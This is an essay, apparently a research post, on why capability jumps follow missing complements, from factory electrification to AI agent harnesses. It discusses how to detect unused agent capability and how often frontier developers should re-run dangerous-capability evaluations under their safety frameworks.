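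*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories changed as they switched from steam to electric power. A steam engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below. Machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, and every shaft turned all day even if only one machine was in use. At first, manufacturers replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft, which engineers called group drive. Finally, they adopted unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts.

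Electricity saved factories little money on energy. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total. The larger gain came from rearranging the factory. With unit drive, machines could stand in the order the work needed them, and cranes could move through the space where the belts had been. An engineer who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20 to 30% with the same machines, floor space and workers. He was also a founder of a company that sold electric motors, so the true figure may be lower, but the new layout was still clearly worth far more than the coal saved.

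Devine reports that by 1904 most engineers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools. But electric motors provided only a quarter of factories' driving power in 1909, about half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) gives several reasons for the delay. Factories built for steam still worked, and scrapping them rarely paid. Power from large central stations became much cheaper only during the First World War. Favourable conditions for investment in the 1920s then encouraged companies to build new plants, which they could design around electricity.

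The result was a surge in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. In US manufacturing, it had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Each year of the 1920s equalled about five years of growth at the old rate, so by 1929 the sector was some forty years ahead of its earlier trend. Annual figures show a faster trend, but someone who measured productivity only once a decade would have recorded a very large jump.

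Electricity's share of this surge is open to dispute, and David and Wright themselves give it only part of the credit. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the war, and hourly wages in industry, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring and tried harder to keep their workers. In Britain, electric power spread through factories faster than in the United States, but manufacturing productivity growth rose only from 0.6% to 1.9% a year. David and Wright suspect that Britain lacked other complements, such as suitable schooling for factory workers.

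Growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main groups of US industries in the 1920s, and economists disagree about why. David and Wright think this suggests a common cause, and add that capital became more productive in the industries that electrified most. Richard Langlois, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), thinks such broad growth points to America's tolerance of creative destruction rather than to any particular technology. Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared electricity use in five countries' factories and found no general productivity bonus. The evidence about individual factories is fairly good, but the evidence that electrification reliably produces a surge after a few decades is much weaker.

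Economists call electricity a general purpose technology because it is useful in many industries. David and Wright quote the definition by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who stress that such technologies open up opportunities rather than supply finished solutions. Better motors make redesigning factories more worthwhile, and better factories increase the demand for motors. This is a positive cross-effect between two kinds of research. Each side captures only part of the gain it creates for the other, so both may invest too little and too late.

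### Technical records and economic effects

The cases differ greatly in how soon a technical advance affected what people produced or did.

| Case | Missing input | Effect on the technical measure | Wider effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watt's engine, 1776 | Accurate cylinders, and money | Sharp improvement in fuel economy | Slow rise over decades |
| Telegraph, 1858 | A durable cable, which was still missing | Jump of 2,085 years, gone within weeks | Very little |
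| Telegraph, 1866 | A durable cable | Jump of 1,335 years | Quick effect on markets |
| Factory electrification | Cheap power and new layouts | Output gains of perhaps 20–30% in individual factories | Faster trend in the 1920s |
| Non-stop flight, 1919 | Range | Jump of 351 years | Slow rise, then rapid growth after 1945 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Data, computing power and a team to combine them | Jump of three to six years, then a faster trend | Rapid adoption by researchers |

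Transatlantic flight had the longest wait between first success and widespread use that anyone can date precisely. Alcock and Brown made the first nonstop crossing in 1919. Regular services by landplane began in 1945, and Air & Space Magazine's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight* reports that the first carried 12 passengers. By 1950, 312,000 people a year were flying across the Atlantic. According to Bowen and Rodrigue, airlines first carried more passengers across it than ocean liners in 1958, 39 years after Alcock and Brown's flight. The record flight only required enough range, but an airline also needed planes that were safe, comfortable and large enough to cover their costs.

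The 1866 transatlantic telegraph needed almost nothing else to be useful, because both continents already had telegraph networks on land and merchants who would pay well for the latest prices. A jump seems to reach the economy quickly if the missing part is the last one needed for practical use, and slowly if it is only the last one needed to set a record.

Jumps also seem less common in the things people care about most. In AI Impacts' data, 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. These averages include jumps that AI Impacts did not consider robust. The Great Eastern broke every record for ship size but never filled its holds. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in energy per dollar.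 They still increased the damage an army could do to a city in a single raid, so cost-effectiveness is a poor measure of how dangerous a technology is.

### Does cheap software escape the lag?

Harnesses should adapt to new technology faster than factories did, partly because they are easier to replace. A developer who writes a better harness loses little by discarding the old one, whereas a factory owner in 1905 would have had to abandon a working building. Harnesses also cost almost nothing to copy. Britain could electrify its factories quickly because American firms had already made the mistakes, and software companies can copy each other's discoveries far faster. The year it took image-recognition researchers to switch to deep learning is probably a better guide to harnesses than the forty years it took factories to switch to electric motors.

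Software is easy to copy, which could also make jumps more visible. Suppose every factory gains 25% in output when it reorganises, and one in twenty does so each year. Each factory's output jumps, but national output rises by only about 1.25% of its original level a year for twenty years. If all the factories reorganised in the same week, national output would jump by 25%. A software update can reach every user of an AI agent in about a week, so the gains from AI may not be spread over years, as the gains from electrification were when factories reorganised at different times.

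However, a harness developer may need days to relieve a bottleneck, while Rosenberg's inventors needed years. This should keep most gaps small, except where a tool depends on a slower complement, such as a regulator's approval.

The history of computers suggests that software does not avoid the delay. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) compared the eras of electricity and information technology in the United States and found a stronger productivity slowdown in the computer era. Software was just as easy to copy then, so the delay presumably came from the time companies needed to reorganise their work and retrain their staff. Much of that still applies to a company adopting AI agents, though a capable enough agent could do some of the reorganising itself, which neither electricity nor the personal computer could do.

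David and Wright think the history of electricity is a good reason not to be disappointed when a new technology shows few results in its early years. But they caution that it cannot guarantee that a surge will eventually come, and cannot be used to predict when. Computers had spread at almost the same rate as electric motors once did, but David and Wright warn that this was more likely to be a coincidence than a sign of the same process at work.

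## Can a jump be seen coming?

In 1910, you could time a plane over land and calculate how quickly it would cross the Atlantic if it had the range. We can sometimes measure slack in AI agents the same way, before the missing tool is available. The mechanisms behind jumps suggest five things to watch.

| What to measure | What would count as a warning | Reason to expect a jump |
|---|---|---|
| The newest model's scores in several harnesses | The gap between best and worst is clearly wider than for the previous model on the same tasks | Some harnesses are holding the model back |
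| The gain from one fixed change of harness, for each new model | The gain in log-odds grows from one generation to the next | Stronger models have more unused ability for tools to release |
| The average number of fatal errors per task | It falls to about four and keeps halving | Small gains in reliability compound over a long task |
| How far failed runs get, and what stops them | More failures come down to one obstacle that a tool could remove | One new tool could turn many failures into successes |
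| How often tools change, and how an older model scores with each new version | The older model's score rises although its weights are fixed | Tooling is scarce, and it can improve in large steps |

These are inferences from the mechanisms, and each can mislead.

### The spread between harnesses

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three harnesses each on CORE-Bench v1.1, a corrected 39-task version of CORE-Bench Hard. The models' reasoning settings varied somewhat between harnesses.

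| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 82% | 90% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 92% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 85% | 95% (Codex CLI) |

The spread is 8 points for Opus 4.5 and 44 points for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's spread is larger mostly because it did badly in CORE-Agent, where it read its answer off an image of a figure in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Across the models tested, agents that read answers off figures after giving up on a paper's original code were right only about half the time.

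As on the original benchmark, a spread like this is a sign that scores could jump when testers change harness, but not that people will suddenly be able to do more. To predict a jump for users, we would need to know how much better the model could do than it does in the best harness they already have.

Chance also widens the spread. If a model scores about 50% on 45 tasks, two equally good harnesses will differ by roughly 8 points on average, and the best and worst of four by roughly 15. Using the same tasks in each harness reduces these figures somewhat. A team that keeps adding harnesses to its tests will therefore see the spread grow even if nothing else changes. Faults can also hide part of a real spread. In Starace's experiment, a software defect halved the spread for Opus 4.7.

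We can also look for slack by counting a task as solved if the model solves it in any harness. By that measure Opus 4.5 solved all 39 tasks, though it scored no more than 90% in any one harness. Nadgir and colleagues take this as a sign that harnesses change which tasks a model can solve, but random failure could also explain it. If Opus 4.5 failed at random at the rates in the table, we would expect three attempts at each task to leave an average of only about 0.1 tasks unsolved. It would be fairer to compare the combined result from the three harnesses with three runs in the same harness.

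### Testing the second sign on CORE-Bench

The original CORE-Bench scores let us test retrospectively whether harness gains grow before a jump. The table shows how much each model's odds of success changed when Claude Code replaced CORE-Agent as its harness. The 95% ranges are rough and treat each model's two scores as independent. The costs come from *CORE-Bench Hard*.

| Model | Released | Odds multiplied by | 95% range | Cost of the Claude Code run |
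|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 1.8 | 0.7 to 4.1 | $66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.6 | $332 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 2.1 | 0.9 to 4.8 | $68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 | 1.9 to 12 | $87 |

In hindsight the gains seem to grow, except with Opus 4.1. But nobody could have seen this pattern on the leaderboard before Opus 4.5 came out, because all four Claude Code results became public together in December. Running the three earlier models in Claude Code would have cost about $466. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains that the leaderboard's team hadn't thought this necessary because it had assumed that models and harnesses were only loosely coupled, so one harness would work for every model.

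If someone had done those runs in October, they would have measured gains of 1.8, 0.7 and 2.1. The range for each includes 1, the value for no effect, so there would have been no clear trend. A forecaster who looked only at the Sonnet models might have expected the next gain to be about 2.4. Opus 4.5 later scored 42% in CORE-Agent, so a gain of 2.4 would have predicted 64% in Claude Code, but it actually scored 78%.

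A forecaster who ignored the gains and extrapolated the scores in Claude Code would have done a little better. A straight line through the two Sonnet models' scores reaches about 69% by the release date of Opus 4.5. Two points make a weak trend, but the forecaster would at least have known that the leaderboard's best score of 51% was too low. The extra runs would have been well worth $466, mainly for showing that existing models could already do better than their leaderboard scores.

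The sign failed a second test with the next generation of models. Anyone who extended the pattern in December would have expected Opus 4.6 to gain even more from Claude Code, but on CORE-Bench v1.1 it scored 100% in the old harness and 92% in Claude Code. The difference is only three tasks, so Claude Code may not be worse, but the scores don't show a growing gain. Even for Opus 4.5, switching to Claude Code multiplied the odds of success by only about 1.9 on this corrected version of the benchmark. The original and corrected versions share at most 29 tasks, and Nadgir and colleagues corrected or removed 15 faulty tasks and 20 that allowed shortcuts. Part of the large gain in 2025 may therefore have come from quirks of the old tasks and their grading.

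Other benchmarks don't show growing gains either. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) mentions that Claude Code showed no major improvement over METR's own harnesses in earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that Codex CLI's advantage over a plain command-line harness on the benchmark's bug reports was 25 points for GPT-5 but only 4 for GPT-5.4. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini and nano gained 12 and 15 points from Codex CLI.

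### Counting errors in failed runs

A benchmark score can stay near zero while an agent is getting much closer to success. Suppose that a long task allows no recovery from mistakes, that mistakes are independent, and that an agent makes λ fatal errors per task on average. (To count them, an evaluator has to repair each error and let the run continue.) The chance of finishing without one is then about $e^{-\lambda}$:

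| Fatal errors per task | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.03% | 2% | 14% | 37% | 61% | 78% |

The 50-step task discussed earlier has an average of four fatal errors if each step fails 8% of the time. An agent with that error rate would complete one task in 50, which looks like almost no ability, but halving the error rate twice would raise its success rate to 37%. If the error rate halves every six months, there would be a year's warning. A tool that removes three quarters of the errors at once would produce the same improvement, but the warning may be much shorter.

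Real benchmarks rise less steeply, because they mix easy tasks with hard ones and agents can repair some mistakes. Forecasters can also easily misjudge where the steep part is. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which some people expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified because benchmarks climb quickly on the "steep part of the s-curve". The best score was already 72%, and the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, but the best score by then was 80.9%. The AI 2027 scenario predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

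In the table above, success rises fastest per halving of the error rate when the success rate is around 37%. Halving the error rate raises success from 72% to only 85%. A low score with a falling number of errors is therefore a better warning of a jump than a high score that is still rising.

Evaluators can also give partial credit for how far an agent gets, but this can reward activity that isn't progress. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one model in 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness. Depending on the release, the agent wrote a patch for 52% to 94% of bugs but fixed only 23% to 39%. Someone who counted patches as partial progress would have seen large improvements in some releases that did little to increase the number of bugs fixed.

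The cause of a failure is more informative. Of the 56 failures that Nadgir and colleagues classified on CORE-Bench v1.1, 18 came from calculating the wrong thing and 14 from running out of time after repeated failed repairs. Another 6 came from software the agent could not install, and 3 from programs that ran too slowly. In one run, Opus 4.6 diagnosed an obscure fault in a program, fixed it and computed the right answer, but the 45-minute limit expired before it could report the result.

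A longer time limit would have immediately turned that failure into a success, but it wouldn't help an agent that was confidently calculating the wrong quantity. A growing share of failures that one change could fix is probably the most direct warning of a jump, because it identifies both the slack and the missing tool. Someone still has to judge what the change would do, and removing one obstacle may only expose the next. Rerunning the failed tasks with the obstacle removed is therefore much stronger evidence than a list of causes.

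### How fast harnesses change

Ben Sghaier and colleagues also measured how often developers release new versions of coding harnesses. Four of the five harnesses they studied averaged between 10 and 18 releases a week. Over the same period, two established programming tools, VS Code and GitHub's command-line program, averaged 0.8 and 0.6. Many coding agents install updates automatically.

Frequent releases make a sudden improvement possible, but they are weak evidence that one is coming. Across 35 releases of Qwen Code, the share of bugs fixed showed no significant upward trend. One of the earliest releases scored highest, at 39%, compared with an average of 30.5%. The latest releases used about 70% more tokens per task than the first nine. Each release was tested on only 50 tasks with two runs, so luck alone would produce a range of roughly ten points across 35 identical releases. The actual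 range was 16 points, so some of the variation is probably real, but it included both gains and declines.

The experiment used only one mid-sized model, Qwen3-Next-80B. If stronger models gain more from tools on hard tasks, a new tool could greatly improve the newest model without improving an older one. Testing each tool release with both models would show this difference. Recording which releases let the agent do something it previously couldn't would also help, since one new form of access may matter more than a hundred small corrections.

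Changes to testers' own tools can also create an apparent jump. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the harness, computing environments and token limits it used for SWE-bench Verified, and scores improved significantly. According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI gave the benchmark a new version number, retested key models and now hides the older results by default. Without those steps, readers of the graph could easily have mistaken the effect of the upgrade for a sudden advance in the models.

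### Forecasts for plain and well-tuned agents

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) accounts for differences between harnesses in its predictions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the paper's simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. The paper fits its low-elicitation forecast to 17 models in the simple harness, and its high-elicitation forecast adds the best results from public leaderboards.

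Both forecasts first use a straight line to predict the leading models' Chatbot Arena ratings from their release dates. Chatbot Arena is a site where people choose between two models' answers. The forecasts then use an S-shaped curve to convert the predicted rating into a benchmark score.

Pimpale and colleagues first compared six versions of this approach on 38 existing models, fitting each version to earlier models and predicting later ones. The version they chose had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points. Another version had a slightly lower error, 8.2 points, but needed benchmark scores that weren't available for all the leading models. Some of these backtests covered only two months. None of the six benchmarks tested agents, so the backtests could not check the predicted effect of better harnesses.

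The table compares the forecasts for January 2026 with the best results that Epoch AI reports for the end of 2025. A score of 1 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, matches human experts.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (bug reports) | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 55% | 66% | 82% |
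| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecast was 6 points too high for bug reports and 16 points too low for cybersecurity. On RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues expected AI to match the experts around December 2026. It did so about a year earlier, although the best result covered only five of the seven problems. The date was within their forecast range of August 2025 to May 2033, but a range of nearly eight years is too wide to be much use as a warning.

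The high-elicitation forecast also had scores on SWE-bench Verified reaching 90% around March 2026, which was close. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a ranking from that April, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%.

The low-elicitation forecast did much worse. It was 54% for January 2026, but Claude 4 Sonnet, released in May 2025, scored 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent. The forecast for January 2028 was 90%, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) shows Claude Opus 5 at 97% in the same minimal harness by September 2026, at least sixteen months early. Mini-SWE-agent differs from the harness Pimpale and colleagues used, which stopped each run after 50 messages. They had also warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low.

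In effect, the forecasts assumed that harness gains would grow. The better harness multiplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of success by about 3.3, and the two forecasts for January 2026 imply a factor of about 5.7. Instead, later models did nearly everything this benchmark required with very little tooling, so plain agents caught up with well-tuned ones.

A narrow spread between harnesses can mean either that tooling doesn't matter or that nobody has looked very hard for better tooling. The two forecasts for Cybench differed by only 11 points, and Pimpale and colleagues thought this was probably because few people had tried to build a good harness for it.

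### How far published tests lag

Warning signs in the newest models are hard to find in research that tests older ones. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers on the use of language models in medicine, law, programming, education and science, and found 18,574 that evaluated a named model. The best model in each paper trailed the best one available at the time of testing by a median of 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and this gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

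At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, the median gap is about nine months of progress. But only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could check gave a test date, so they had to estimate many of the dates. For the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months. Those papers may be more carefully done than the rest, so the true gap is uncertain.

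This audit measures how far the models lag, but not how far the harnesses do. Harness lag is hard to estimate because papers often omit their settings. Only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on, yet just over half of abstracts included conclusions about "AI" in general.

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how small losses can compound. If nine aspects of a test, such as the model version, prompts and tools, each preserve 90% of what the best setup would achieve, and the losses multiply, only 39% remains. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because real settings can compensate for each other. They also don't know how many of the papers' findings would change with a current model and a better harness. Still, a reader who relied on this literature could easily mistake an old limitation for a current one, and then see its disappearance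 as a jump.

### Tools that nobody has built

The easiest slack to find is the capability that existing tools would unlock. An evaluator can run the same model in the harnesses that people already use, or in an elaborate one to preview what the next model might do alone. Computers can also search for better harnesses, often for $1 to $10 per design tested, but some of the apparent improvement is luck. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that, for every search method tried, accuracy fell by more than 10% between the tasks used to choose a harness and fresh tasks. Evaluators who use such a search to estimate slack should therefore measure it on tasks that the search didn't use.

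A tool also doesn't have to exist before the test begins. Live-SWE-agent starts with little more than a shell and lets the model write its own tools while it fixes a bug. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), a model with fixed weights rewrites the code of its own harness. It can find faults by reading the code, such as a failure to report whether a command succeeded. In one experiment that began with mini-SWE-agent, ten rounds produced six accepted changes. The agents improved overall, though some intermediate versions did worse. Tests that let a model build or change its tools can reveal unused capability, provided the model can build the tools it needs in the time available.

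They can't cover tools that depend on somebody else, such as access to an insurer's computer system or a laboratory robot. An evaluator may be able to imitate these with a mock system or a person who carries out the agent's requests. If performance then rises sharply, the lack of that tool was holding the agent back. The result doesn't show when the real tool will become available, and evaluators can't use this method for tools they haven't thought of.

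Statistical forecasts have the same blind spot. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed for a given amount of training computation. It fitted this boundary to earlier models and checked it on those released in the following months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected 98%, but in mathematics the boundary kept moving up.

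If developers found a fundamentally better way to train models, Zhang and colleagues would see an unusual number of new models above the line. If they tracked agents, new tooling would presumably show up in the same way. By then the models or tools would already exist, so the method can detect a jump quickly but can't predict one whose cause is new.

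## When should AI systems be evaluated?

Evaluators who can't predict a new tool can still decide when to test again and how large a safety margin to leave. Companies usually test a model for dangerous abilities shortly before release. The results can become outdated even if the model's weights don't change, because people keep changing the tools it uses.

### Why a test result expires

Suppose a company finds that its model can't break into a well-defended network. Three months later, someone writes a harness that keeps track of every machine the model has already reached, and the attack now works. The company was right about the agent it tested, but it released the model, which customers can put into a different harness.

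Some results are too low from the start because the testers chose a poor harness, as with Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. More careful testing can prevent that, but it can't account for tools that nobody has written yet. The company therefore has to test again later or leave a margin between the ability it measures and the ability it considers dangerous.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests models with the best scaffolds available at the time. It treats any single result as a lower bound on what a model might do in the world, because scaffolds and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities keep improving.

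An evaluation result can also become outdated when models are run for longer. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff who used a new long-running model internally saw failures that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on those failures. The failures involved the model's behaviour rather than new abilities, but tests of ability have the same weakness if they stop an agent after an hour and customers let it run for a week.

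A company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them. People who retest the model may be able to alert the public to a new danger, but the original safety margin has to cover every tool anyone later builds for it.

### Four triggers for a new test

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model, or much more training compute | Abilities that come from training | Better tools for a model already in use | A full evaluation for each major model |
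| A fixed interval | Small changes that add up | A sudden change, until the next date | Predictable, but deadlines can rush the work |
| A material change in tooling | A new tool or form of access when it arrives | Gradual improvement, and tools built by outsiders | Someone has to judge a constant stream of updates |
| A warning sign | Whatever the chosen measure tracks | Abilities that the measure doesn't cover | Cheap to watch, but false alarms lead to expensive tests |

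Training compute has become a less reliable trigger for evaluation. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before, so a model's abilities can now grow a lot before its total compute does. A compute trigger can also falsely reassure a company when tooling is scarce, because the company tests each new model on schedule, finds little improvement, and misses the growing capability that better tools could unlock.

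If evaluations run every six months, a tool that appears at a random time is tested an average of three months later. Triggering a test when a new tool appears would remove that delay, but a developer mostly knows about changes to its own products and may not hear about a customer's private harness until someone misuses it. Warning signs, such as a growing number of failures with a single fixable cause, can reveal unused capability before the missing tool arrives, though none has a good track record yet.

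### What companies and the EU require

Anthropic used to treat better tooling as a reason to test a model again. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full evaluation when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model fully evaluated. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing. The policy also required a full evaluation after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements, including agent scaffolding. Anthropic used calendar time for these improvements because it had no way to measure how much they added.

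That interval was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) explains that one round of tests finished three days late but was better because the teams had more time to draw out the model's abilities. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic moved to six months in October 2024 to avoid rushed work. Longer intervals leave results more out of date, but a rushed test with poor tools can underestimate a model just as badly.

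Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains neither of the 2025 triggers. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly available models. Between reports, it will publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

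A new harness for an existing model isn't on that list. Anthropic could still consider one in its next report, but promising a report is a weaker commitment than promising to repeat the tests with current tools. Each report may describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a tool that appears just after that date could go about seven months without a published analysis.

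OpenAI comes closer to requiring a new evaluation when tools change. Its Preparedness Framework covers internal and external agents that substantially extend what AI can do. It also covers existing models whose deployment changes so much, for example through significant new features, that the earlier assessment no longer fits. OpenAI decides what counts as significant. It also promises to watch for better elicitation techniques and reassess its tests when necessary.

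OpenAI (2026) added the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets new laws in California and the EU, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The company commits to deciding every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risks have changed.

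The exception for unchanged capabilities is difficult to apply when a model has the same weights but better tools, because OpenAI would need to run some tests to know whether its capabilities have changed.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, is more explicit about tools. Signatories must update their report on a model if something materially undermines their case that its risks are acceptable. The code's examples include further training, access to more tools and more computing power per answer. The code also calls for light tests at trigger points, which companies can define by time, training compute or what the model can access, among other things.

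The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, set a goal of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version has no such schedule. Google DeepMind regularly tests its strongest models with suitable scaffolding and sets thresholds meant to trigger an alert before a model becomes dangerous. It may test more often or change those thresholds if faster progress makes the buffer between alert and danger too small. Of these approaches, this one deals most directly with acceleration, although it leaves a lot to the company's judgment.

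Company policies also matter because lawmakers borrow from them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

The policies are still changing. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework because it considered the original, written mostly in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still uses the 2025 version's categories and its two levels, High and Critical.

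OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, also argues for earlier checks. It proposes that developers should be required to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would catch dangerous abilities before release, but the checks would still be tied to changes in the model rather than the tools.

### What better tools are worth

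To choose a margin, a company needs a rough estimate of how much capability better tools could add. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain. A technique's gain is how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without it. If a search tool raises a model's score as much as using five times the training compute would, its gain is 5.

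Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results on tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating data for further training. Most of these techniques improved models as much as multiplying training compute by more than 5 would, and some as much as multiplying it by more than 20. One good technique could therefore have improved a model more than a fourfold increase in training compute, which was enough to require a full evaluation under Anthropic's 2025 policy.

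These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from much weaker models, and today's models may already do some of what the techniques added. Some of the techniques changed the models' weights. The gains also cannot simply be multiplied together, since two tools may fix the same mistakes. But the unit is still useful because it puts gains from tooling on the same scale as a compute trigger.

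Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the model it tested and a dangerous one. If a model's effective compute grew fourfold before the next test, only a factor of 1.5 would remain for gains from better tools. The typical technique studied by Davidson and colleagues would have produced a gain more than three times that size.

Anthropic gave up the fixed buffer in 2024 after finding that it couldn't predict such gains with confidence. In one area, it had not designed its tests around the buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but noted that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Under its 2025 policy, it was instead to make informal forecasts of how much further training and better elicitation would raise test results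 before the next round.

More formal forecasts have had mixed results. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of how well-tuned agents would perform was too high on bug reports but too low on cybersecurity contests. Underestimating capability is more worrying for a company setting a safety margin.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has estimated that good tooling adds the equivalent of about nine months of model progress. The size of that gain depends on how fast models are improving. If time horizons double every 210 days, nine months of progress multiplies them by 2.5. If they double every 3.6 months, it multiplies them by 5.7. The estimate is also an average, and gains vary between tests. Switching to Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench but did not measurably change its time horizon in METR's tests.

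### Working out the margin

Suppose tests are t months apart, time horizons double every d months, and better tooling multiplies the horizon by k. If the two kinds of progress simply multiply, the horizon can grow between tests by a factor of

$$m = k \times 2^{t/d}.$$

Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. With six months between tests and no unusual change in tooling, m is about 3.2. If a new tool also doubles the horizon, m is about 6.3.

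Suppose a company measures a horizon of 10 hours and would consider 40 hours dangerous. After six months of model progress alone, the horizon would be about 32 hours, so a test then would still come before the limit was reached. With the new tool as well, the horizon would be 63 hours, already past the limit. The tool raises the horizon as much as 3.6 months of model progress would. To keep total growth between tests at 3.2-fold despite such a tool, the company would have to test every 2.4 months.

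Much less growth occurred over the same interval a few years ago. The first three doubling times here come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025).

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth if tooling also doubles the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 210 days | 1.8-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 2.0-fold | 4.0-fold |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 2.6-fold | 5.1-fold |
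| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 3.2-fold | 6.3-fold |

When Anthropic chose a six-month testing interval in 2024, time horizons roughly doubled between tests. Limiting growth to one doubling would now require a test about every 3.6 months. The interval may need to shrink again, because METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, horizons would grow tenfold in six months even without a new tool.

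The 6.3-fold figure is too high for some purposes. A released model's weights are fixed, so if a company fully tests every new model, the margin for each one has to cover only improvements in tools, which is a factor of 2 in this example. The larger figure applies when a company keeps releasing improved models without repeating the full test. METR also chooses a suitable harness for each model, so its trend already includes ordinary improvements in tools, and k should count only improvements beyond those.

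In other ways, the figure is too low. It leaves out the time a full evaluation takes, which Anthropic aimed to keep to about a month under its 2025 policy. Adding that month to the six months raises growth from 3.2-fold to nearly 3.9-fold, not counting gains from any new tool.

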